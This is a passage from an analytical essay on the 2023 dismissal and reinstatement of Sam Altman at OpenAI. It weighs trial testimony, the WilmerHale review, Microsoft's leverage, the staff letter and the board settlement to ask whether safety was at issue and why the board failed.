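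Murati has since supplied some of the missing information herself. In a recorded deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, she said she had worried that Altman would tell two people opposite things, according to Bensinger and Babu (2026), who covered the trial for Reuters. When lawyers asked whether by the autumn of 2023 she had found Altman candid and truthful with her, she said "Not always," according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). She answered yes when they asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had pitted executives against one another.

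So the main charges in the memo no longer rest on Sutskever's trust in Murati, but they still depend heavily on her account. Most of what is in the memo and the screenshots came from her, so they don't independently corroborate her testimony. Sutskever's own experience with Pachocki is separate evidence, and so are the independent directors' dealings with Altman.

Nearly all of the charges in the table concern how Altman managed people. Only the one about GPT-4 Turbo has to do with safety.

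### GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board

OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, which was already on the market. In a section of the memo with "lying" in its title, Sutskever wrote that Altman had misled Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, one of the company's senior lawyers, on sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board.

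Murati testified under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Dupré, who relies on The Verge's account of the deposition. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

She heard the statement directly from Altman, so she is a good witness that he made it. Whether it was false depends on what the lawyers had advised, which she knew less directly. An honest misunderstanding of that advice would have looked much the same to her, although she evidently did not think it was one.

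Musk's side went further than the evidence from Murati and Sutskever. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Molo's question was not evidence that Altman had done either. Sutskever, whose memo had raised the matter, had thought in 2023 that he knew whether the model had gone through the safety board and whether Altman was for or against sending it there, but he testified that he did not know either.

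The charge is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns an alleged false statement about a safety review of a new version of a model that people were already using. If true, it would still matter a good deal, because a review that the chief executive can avoid by inventing a legal opinion offers little protection.

Toner made a broader claim of the same kind in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well these were working. This is the most direct connection any of the former directors has made between the dismissal and safety, but it comes from only one of them, and she has a reason to defend the decision.

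### ChatGPT, the startup fund and Helion

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about a year before Altman's dismissal. Toner testified that the board learned of the release through social media, not from the company's leaders, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She said she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". According to Business Insider's courtroom report, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner first became aware of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. The two accounts can both be true, and Altman did not tell her in either.

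Zilis, who was a director at the time, supports Toner's account. She testified that she was upset about the release and that "the entire board raised concern" about its happening without any communication. Zilis has what Piedmont Exedra calls a close and complicated relationship with Musk, so there is reason for caution about her testimony in his lawsuit. But she and Toner agree on this point even though they are not in the same camp.

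The board got no notice of ChatGPT's release. This is about as well established as anything in the dispute, but it is much less clear that the silence was deceptive. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, built it on a model that had finished training months earlier, and does not seem to have expected it to attract so much attention. A chief executive could think in good faith that such a release was too small to bring to the board. The directors might reply that releasing a chatbot to the public was the sort of decision about how fast to move that a mission-driven board existed to discuss. Both positions seem reasonable, and neither implies that anyone lied.

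Other complaints concerned money. For some years Altman was personally the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said in the 2024 interview that he had not told the board this and had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he did not profit from it, and he gave up control of the fund in 2024. His ownership is on record, but the public has mainly Toner's account of what he told the directors about it.

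Zilis also objected to a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy startup in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She said the idea "felt super out of left field" and wondered why OpenAI would bet heavily on a speculative technology. In this case, though, the two men had disclosed their investments to the board. Her complaint was therefore about judgement and a known conflict of interest. She left the board in March 2023, so her unease about Helion does not explain any director's vote in November.

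Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe and the chip startup Cerebras, in which Altman has a stake. Such questions arise at many companies whose chief executive is an active investor. They bear on whether a board should watch the chief executive closely, but have little bearing on whether the company's products are safe.

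### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper on costly signals through her research centre at Georgetown. These are actions that make a promise believable because they would be damaging to someone who did not mean it. Their examples included AI companies. They suggested that the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry and cut corners, and they credited Anthropic with holding back its own chatbot, Claude, at some commercial cost.

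This passage in an academic paper is the clearest sign that any of the four directors disagreed with OpenAI about pace, and it concerns a release that was already eleven months old when the paper appeared. No proposal from Toner to the board to slow anything down has surfaced.

Altman complained to Helen Toner that criticism from a director could damage the company while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. He then looked into having her removed. He had some support, including Sutskever's at one point.

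The dispute is about how Altman tried to remove Toner from the board. Toner said in a 2024 interview that he had lied to other directors to push her out. The New York Times had reported in 2023 that directors believed he had told one of them that McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley called this false. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board. In March 2024, Altman said he should have handled the disagreement with a director with "more grace and care".

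Toner had a personal stake because Altman had been trying to remove her from the board before she voted to dismiss him. This is a fair reason to discount her account somewhat, but it does little to explain the outcome. She had one vote in four, and Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year before her paper came out.

The allegation that Altman told one director something false about another, in order to change who sat on the board, bears most directly on the board's authority. If it is true, he was interfering with the only body that could dismiss him. It would have been ordinary for a chief executive just to tell directors that he thought one of their colleagues had behaved badly. The public evidence leans towards the directors' version, but it consists largely of what they said to one another afterwards.

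### The directors' account under oath

Toner told the jury by video that she had based her vote on a pattern rather than any one of these incidents. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she said in testimony that Ortutay and O'Brien quote. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She also mentioned what she called "his manipulation of board processes" and his management, which two members of his inner team had raised with the directors. Sutskever's approach to her had been a starting point.

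The jury saw McCauley's recorded testimony the next day. Her "buckets of concerns", according to The Mendocino Voice, were resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. She described repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior" and a "toxic culture" in which others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

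Both women have an interest in defending their decision, but the consistency of their account counts in their favour. The board's statement of November 2023 said that a lack of candour had hindered the directors' work, and two and a half years later the women repeated that complaint under oath, in more detail. If they had acted from some other motive, such as a wish to slow OpenAI down, one might expect it to have shown at some point, particularly in a trial where Musk's side would have welcomed it.

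A pattern is also hard to refute, because Altman could answer each incident separately without changing the directors' overall impression. An impression built from many ambiguous incidents may be wrong even if every incident happened. But people usually lose trust in someone this way, and few boards get proof of a single flagrant lie.

### Altman's answer, and the denials that safety was the cause

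Altman took the stand on 12 May. Molo's first question on cross-examination was "Are you completely trustworthy?", and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." He told the court that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest and believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

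Answers about Altman's general character cannot settle whether a particular statement to Murati or to a director was true. But his critics' testimony supports a better defence than the one he gave, because it fits a man who hates confrontation and agrees with whoever is in the room at least as well as it fits one who sets out to deceive. Murati said that Altman had trouble "making decisions on big controversial things" and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Sutskever's complaint about the Amodei episode was that Altman would not say yes or no. When Eddy asked Sutskever what the lying had been in the episode with Pachocki, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things.

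A chief executive who gives directors reassuring answers because he dislikes conflict leaves them as badly informed as one who does so because he is scheming. The difference in motive therefore matters less to a board than it seems to, though it matters a great deal in judging Altman as a person.

Several people in a position to know have said that safety was not the cause of Altman's dismissal. Lightcap told employees so the day after, though he was trying to calm a frightened company. Shear's denial counts for more, because the directors had just appointed him. He wrote that he had checked their reasons before taking the job, and that he would not have accepted without their support for commercialising OpenAI's models. That support is hard to reconcile with the idea that the board dismissed Altman to slow the business down.

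Murati may be the most useful witness, because she confirmed under oath much of what the directors believed about Altman but did not reach their conclusion. She testified that her issue with him was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos." She supported his return because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she had no commercial reason to be kind to him.

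### The WilmerHale review

The only formal investigation of the dismissal is the inquiry Altman agreed to when he returned. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale, and two senior partners in New York, Hallie Levin and Anjan Sahni, led the work.

WilmerHale reviewed the events around the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. It looked at the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and at others it found itself. The firm went through more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives.

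In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's findings. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. WilmerHale also found that the directors acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company. The review concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

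On the same day, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and reinstated Altman as a director. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) described the announcement as an attempt to end the affair, and many people took it as an exoneration.

WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss him. It leaves open whether they had good reason to, and OpenAI's bylaws did not require them to have a reason at all. One commentator argued that lying to the board would surely have made removal mandatory, so WilmerHale must have found no lies. That inference is sensible, but it depends on a standard that the summary of the review does not define.

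According to the summary, WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This confirmed that the directors had given their real reason for removing him. The summary contains no finding on whether the accusation was true, which was what most people wanted to know.

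Critics complained at once that OpenAI did not publish a full report. One of them had predicted that only a summary favourable to Altman would appear, and also worried that an inquiry limited to the dismissal could miss much of his earlier conduct. The same critic had heard that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality, which would have discouraged employees from speaking against a reinstated chief executive. This claim is second-hand and hard to check. Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

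The complaint about publication is strong. The new board hired WilmerHale, received its findings in briefings, and decided what the public would see, when it had good reason to want the matter closed. Companies often keep such findings private to protect witnesses and avoid lawsuits, and Sutskever, when asked, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. But readers of the summary cannot tell which allegations the firm examined or what it concluded about any of them. Its finding about safety is more credible than the rest, because Shear and Murati agree with it and nothing Toner or McCauley told the jury contradicts it.

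### When a dispute about oversight is a dispute about safety

The directors almost certainly dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, which is the explanation both they and WilmerHale give. No one with direct knowledge has testified that they did it to stop a dangerous product. The evidence for a dispute over the company's pace and commercialization consists of a passage in Toner's paper and some irritation about how ChatGPT was released.

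McCauley's testimony gives the best reason to think that the directors' concerns about honesty and oversight were also about safety. She testified that the nonprofit structure had made her "cautiously optimistic" when she joined, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. By 2023 she doubted that the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the commercial company, and she thought that "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". On this view, directors who want to be able to stop a dangerous model need to be able to trust what they are told about the company's models. If they wait until there is a dangerous model before dealing with a chief executive they don't trust, they may never find out about it.

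David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness on nonprofits for Musk's side, made a similar argument. Asked to assume that Altman had skipped the review of GPT-4 Turbo and misled people about it, he said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

The argument is sound up to a point, but it can be applied too broadly. If it were enough that the directors might someday need the truth, almost any quarrel about candour at an AI company would count as a safety dispute. A stricter test is whether the unreliable information was about things the board needed to know to judge safety. The episode with the deployment safety board passes that test, as does Toner's claim about the company's formal safety processes. The attempt to remove her passes it in part, since it concerned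 who would judge safety. The startup fund, Helion, the Amodeis and the treatment of Pachocki do not pass it, although they could reasonably have made the directors trust Altman less about everything else.

By that standard, safety was part of the dispute, but probably not the largest part. Safety governance depends on the chief executive telling the board the truth, and the directors were trying to enforce that condition. Whether a board can do so is worth testing, and in November 2023 the directors failed. But they asked OpenAI's employees and investors to accept, without examples, that Altman had not been candid, and never asked them to choose between him and a hazard they could examine for themselves.

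## Formal authority and effective control: why the dismissal did not last

OpenAI's employees and investors refused to accept the dismissal on the directors' word alone. Nobody else had the legal power to overrule the directors, but within five days they had reversed their decision, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

The board had formal authority under its bylaws and the law, but it lacked the effective control to make the dismissal last. In most companies, a board with formal authority also has enough effective control, so the difference rarely matters. If a mining company's board dismisses a popular manager and half the engineers leave with him, the company still owns the mine. OpenAI had much less to fall back on, because it depended on several hundred people who could resign and on computers that belonged to Microsoft.

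### A valid decision

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that all four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November, the day before they announced it. Four signatures were enough under the 2016 bylaws, as long as the four also removed Altman and Brockman from the board. WilmerHale later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion.

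The people who wanted the decision reversed had no comparable power. Investors had no votes on the board. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that even Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had "zero voting rights". The technology news site GeekWire quoted his deposition in its review of more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft's investment did give it one formal power, a right to approve "Major Decisions" such as changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The partners' votes depended on how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. None of these examples covers the choice of a chief executive, and nobody seems to have argued in November 2023 that Microsoft could block the dismissal.

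Only the directors could reverse their decision, and they eventually did. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Taylor told the jury the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. The directors still had their formal authority on the last day of the crisis, and they used it to hand over control.

### The employees' money

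In November 2023 OpenAI's employees were probably a few weeks away from a large payday. Part of their pay came as profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of the commercial company's future profits. These units were not traded on a stock exchange, but employees could sell them when the company arranged a tender offer, in which investors buy units at a set price.

Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and could have closed as soon as the following month, but Altman's dismissal put it in doubt. The sale resumed after he returned, and Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that Thrive's group would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly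 more.

If OpenAI's 770 employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have averaged about $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower because other investors could sell too. Employees also had a longer-term interest in the company's survival, since any units they kept would be worth little if the researchers left.

The evidence does not establish that the staff revolted for the money. Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his equity. According to a trial report reposted by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the staff letter because she feared that without Altman the employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to safety. This testimony doesn't rule money out, since people seldom admit in court to acting out of greed, but it does show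 that an employee could want Altman back without caring about the tender offer or even admiring him.

### Microsoft's computers, rights and job offer

Microsoft obtained exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing in 2019, so OpenAI could not easily move its work elsewhere. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. According to GeekWire's trial report, Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that the investment had been a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. He therefore had a strong reason to keep OpenAI's researchers at work, whoever employed them. Nothing in the exhibits GeekWire describes suggests he threatened to cut off the computing supply.

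Microsoft also had rights to what the researchers had already built. Luciano-Adams reports that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft expanded access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, and exclusive rights to commercialise it. Microsoft could also place 20 of its own engineers at OpenAI, and Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers there a Microsoft employee.

These rights gave Microsoft some protection if OpenAI collapsed. Nadella had told the podcaster Kara Swisher that "we are below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyers presented this to the jury as a claim to control OpenAI, but Nadella replied that he had meant the technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. If OpenAI imploded, he said, Microsoft would still have its position in the AI under development: "It all just doesn't disappear." His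 explanation is plausible, but it also means that the directors could not take the technology away from Microsoft by closing the company.

The job offer mattered most. On the morning after the dismissal, Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." That evening he passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who had a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), ready to register when the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a higher figure from Nadella's testimony, up to $29 billion. Even the lower figure comes to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees.

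Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He said that hiring OpenAI's staff "was definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been their joining a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. This fits what he did at the time. On Monday, while the directors were still holding out, Microsoft signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

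But an offer can put pressure on a board even if it isn't meant to. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

Musk's lawsuit accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late, and the judge then dismissed all of them, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft. That outcome does little to settle how much influence Microsoft had in November 2023.

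### The executives, the investors and Sutskever

The directors needed managers, especially Murati, to carry out their decision. They told her on the evening of 16 November. The next day she called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she was soon working to bring him back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him that she had rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. When Altman asked how things were going with the directors, she answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors had decided to appoint Shear instead, and she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Her name was first on the staff letter.

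Toner told the jury that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had helped bring about the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an interest in sharing the blame, but she is probably right on this point. Murati could have told the staff that some of the strongest complaints about Altman came from his own management team, and they would have found it hard to dismiss those complaints as the work of outsiders.

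Murati may never have wanted Altman dismissed. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related", and in September 2022 she had put many of them in a document that she apparently shared with him. She may only have wanted him to behave better. The directors seem to have counted on her support for a dismissal she had not asked for.

Sutskever had wanted Altman dismissed, but he misjudged how the staff would react. In his deposition he said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". When he signed their letter on Monday, the other three directors could still outvote him, but they had lost the support of the only one of them who worked at the company, and whose opinion its researchers respected most. Murati told Scott that morning that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked whether it was for real this time, she said it seemed so and that Sutskever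 had signed.

Sutskever changed sides after Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff and most of them threatened to quit. According to *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026), he told the jury, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." He did not say that he had come to trust Altman.

Investors had less direct power than the staff or Microsoft. They could refuse to put in more money, which would hurt a company that spent as heavily as OpenAI, but not within a week. Their strongest immediate leverage was the tender offer. Thrive was going to buy the employees' units and was also campaigning for Altman's return, so employees could easily see that the sale and his return were connected.

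### The staff letter

The letter of 20 November combined these pressures. Its signatories demanded that the whole board resign and, according to Mobile World Live, asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and the former director Will Hurd. They also told the directors they would go to Microsoft, which had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees," as quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know*.

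The number of signatures rose quickly. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that the first 500 or so signatories included several executives, and that the total had passed 700 by Monday afternoon. Sources differ on the final number. The Irish Times gave 747 of the 770 employees, another widely repeated count is 745, and Field writes of more than 750. Most of the difference is probably because people were still signing while journalists were counting.

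Such near-unanimity is rare in any workplace, and OpenAI's employees did not all think alike. Some, like Campbell, worked on safety and might have sympathised with the directors. But almost all employees can threaten to leave without agreeing on whether the dismissal was justified, as a small example can show.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose each employee has units worth $2 million if everybody stays and 2(1 − *x*) million dollars if a fraction *x* of the staff leaves. Suppose each employee would also give up $0.4 million to avoid the trouble of moving. Staying is then worth 2(1 − *x*) + 0.4 million dollars. An employee who leaves loses the units. An ordinary employer offers a similar salary and a $0.5 million bonus, while Microsoft replaces the full $2 million.

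| Share of colleagues who leave | Value of staying | Value of leaving for an ordinary employer | Value of leaving with a matching offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.4 million | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 65% | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 95% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 100% | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |

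If employees can go only to ordinary employers, each does better by staying until 95 per cent of the others have left. A threat of mass resignation would be hard to believe, because almost everyone would lose by carrying it out. With a matching offer, each employee does better by leaving once they expect more than 20 per cent of their colleagues to go, and every further departure makes leaving more attractive.

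The matching offer alone doesn't cause an exodus, because if nobody else leaves, staying is still worth $2.4 million and leaving only $2 million. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are therefore both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what employees expect one another to do. In November 2023 many were angry enough to move first, and the letter let the rest see how many had signed. The first 500 signatures were 65 per cent of the staff, well past the tipping point in this example.

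Employees could not be sure that Microsoft would replace their equity in full. If they had put the chance at 60 per cent and otherwise expected nothing, the offer would have been worth $1.2 million to them and the tipping point would have been 60 per cent. Five hundred signatures would still have been only just enough.

The example leaves out the difference between signing the letter and resigning. Employees risked little by signing, and their signatures made an actual move less likely by pushing the directors to give in. That is why Campbell could sign a threat to join Microsoft because she did not want her colleagues to end up there. The example also leaves out that the letter began to circulate while many employees were presumably asleep, which explains some of the speed. The directors couldn't know how many of the 745 or so would have left, but if half of them had, the other half would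 have had much less reason to stay.

### What holding out would have achieved

The directors tried to find another way to keep the company going. They appointed Shear after two other technology executives reportedly turned them down. They also considered a merger with Anthropic, which they discussed on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend. Sutskever testified in his deposition that the proposal would have had Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership, and that he did not know which side had suggested it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

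Sutskever did not know what the obstacles to merging with a competitor were. Microsoft would probably have been one, because a merger of the commercial company was among the "Major Decisions" that needed its approval. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft.

By Monday night the board could settle or hold out. If it held out and the staff left, the charity would still control OpenAI's name, its models and a nearly empty company. The researchers would continue their work under Altman in a Microsoft subsidiary. Microsoft already had rights to the technology and owned the computers. The subsidiary would have no charity above it and no legal duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

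For directors who wanted a check on Altman, this outcome would have been worse than his return. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

Holding out might still have slowed the work down. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* estimated during the crisis that founding a new startup would probably have set Altman and Brockman back more than a year, while the move to Microsoft might mean a delay of only four to six months. These were quick estimates, and the real delay could have been longer. Some employees might have gone to Google or Anthropic, or founded their own companies. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous could value even a six-month delay. But the directors had not dismissed Altman to delay the work, and by holding out they would have given up the charity's control over the researchers.

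A better argument for holding out concerns reputation. If a board gives way whenever staff threaten to leave, they will know that the threat works. By holding out, the three directors might have shown that OpenAI's board meant what it said. But the board would then have had little left to govern, so the demonstration would have mostly benefited other boards.

### "Consistent with the mission"

Before the settlement, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, recalled in his deposition that she put it "even more directly than that". The employees quoted the remark in their letter as evidence that the directors were unfit to oversee the company.

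By Toner's later account, a lawyer told her that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. Fortune reported her reply that even the company's collapse might "align with the mission". A fiduciary duty is a director's legal obligation to act for the organisation rather than for herself. Toner owed hers to a charity whose purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and OpenAI had warned its investors that this purpose came before profit. The lawyer's argument was therefore weak if it meant that she had to save the business no matter what, but stronger if it meant that directors should not throw away a charity's most valuable asset for nothing.

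As a general principle, Toner's remark is hard to reject. If a company exists to make a dangerous technology safe, there must be some circumstances in which it should close. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" of this kind, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". Murati reached a similar judgement when she backed Altman's return to stop the company from falling apart.

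Closing OpenAI during the crisis probably would not have served its safety mission. To do so, it would have had to stop dangerous work or move that work into safer hands, and neither was likely when most of the researchers had an offer to continue at Microsoft. The directors had also not accused Altman of building anything so dangerous that the company had to close.

The remark makes more sense as a move in a negotiation. The directors had no money to offer and had lost the support of the managers. Their remaining leverage was that they might refuse to settle, which would frighten people only if they believed the directors could live with the consequences. Murati did believe it, and texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". Her text summarized their views in an angry moment and is not good evidence of why they had dismissed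 him. But the employees believed it too, and the threat to let the company die worked badly on them because they could leave first. It gave them one more reason to look for safety at Microsoft.

### The settlement

The agreement of 21 November was a lopsided bargain. The directors had almost no bargaining power left, but they still won some terms that Altman and the staff had not wanted. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) fairly describes the people behind the dismissal as either out or "severely chastened", but omits these terms.

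The staff had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat. He was the only member of the new board who knew firsthand why the old one had acted. The staff had also asked for Taylor and Hurd as new directors, but only Taylor was appointed, along with Summers.

Altman and Brockman did not return to the board, which Altman seems to have conceded late in the talks. On Tuesday morning he was still describing a board of five to Microsoft's executives, and Nadella asked whether the plan was still for Summers, one other person "and you three". This suggests that Altman expected to be a member. Later that day he proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive only. He also accepted an inquiry into his conduct, which Taylor was to handle.

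Altman's messages suggest that he agreed to these terms reluctantly. Smith warned him, "Your future would be decided by Larry," and called Summers too "mercurial" to be worth the risk. Smith apparently assumed that Taylor and D'Angelo might disagree about Altman, leaving Summers with the deciding vote. Altman wrote that he would accept the terms, adding, "It's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether Microsoft could accept them too.

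Altman's consulting Microsoft about board candidates is the part of the settlement hardest to reconcile with the view that the charity was still in charge. The candidates' names became public at the trial, and GeekWire published them. Nadella acknowledged that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott's reaction to Greene was "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions.

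Microsoft had no vote, but in practice it could keep some people off the November 2023 board, though it could not dictate who joined. Neither of the candidates whom Nadella rejected got a seat. But none of the people whom Microsoft's executives suggested in the published messages joined that month, and Summers joined despite Smith's objection. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, therefore went too far, at least about this board, when he told reporters that a profit-seeking corporation had essentially chosen the directors of a charity.

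In return for these terms, the departing directors agreed to reverse Altman's dismissal, give up their own seats and drop Shear as chief executive. D'Angelo, the only one of the four who stayed, would have one vote in three. The remaining protection against Altman depended on the two new directors, Taylor and Summers, because D'Angelo could not outvote them if they came to trust him. The settlement contained no known promise that Altman would stay off the board, and he rejoined it less than four months later.

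## Poor execution or a structural limit: could the directors have prevailed?

It is hard to say whether the directors were bound to lose. The board may have had enough power and used it badly, in which case a better-prepared board could have made the dismissal last. Or perhaps no group of outside directors, however well prepared, could have won against the staff, the investors and Microsoft together.

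In *OpenAI*, a post about Sutskever's deposition, the AI commentator thezvi thinks the dismissal would have worked, and Murati could have become chief executive, if the people behind it had been open about their reasons from the start and had otherwise executed it well. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* gives a structural explanation, describing a board and a nonprofit firewall "unable to withstand the unfettered force of raw money power".

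*OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, published by the business school INSEAD, concedes that the board "was not at its best" but argues that the founders had probably set it up to fail. One of its reasons is that the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit. That is wrong about Toner, who joined two and a half years after OpenAI created its commercial company. Its point about the founders is more convincing, because by 2023 one of the three founders on the board wanted to remove another, and the outside directors had to take sides.

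### The speed of the decision

Sutskever voted for the dismissal but later criticised how the board carried it out. In his deposition he said that "the process was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had been a director for about six years, so the criticism applies to him too. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers, which is some reason to discount testimony that favours OpenAI. But he also said a lot that day that was damaging to Altman, and WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable.

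*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes Toner as saying in 2024 that by late October, weeks before the vote, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to dismiss Altman. But they prepared too little for the days after the vote. Sutskever knew the staff better than the other three directors did, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so it is not surprising that the board had no plan for a revolt.

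The directors even chose a poor day for the announcement. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) quotes Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, who thought a Friday announcement gave employees no chance to have the conversations that might have reassured them. If the directors had waited until Monday morning, a new chief executive could have spoken to the staff in person, but the news might have leaked over the weekend.

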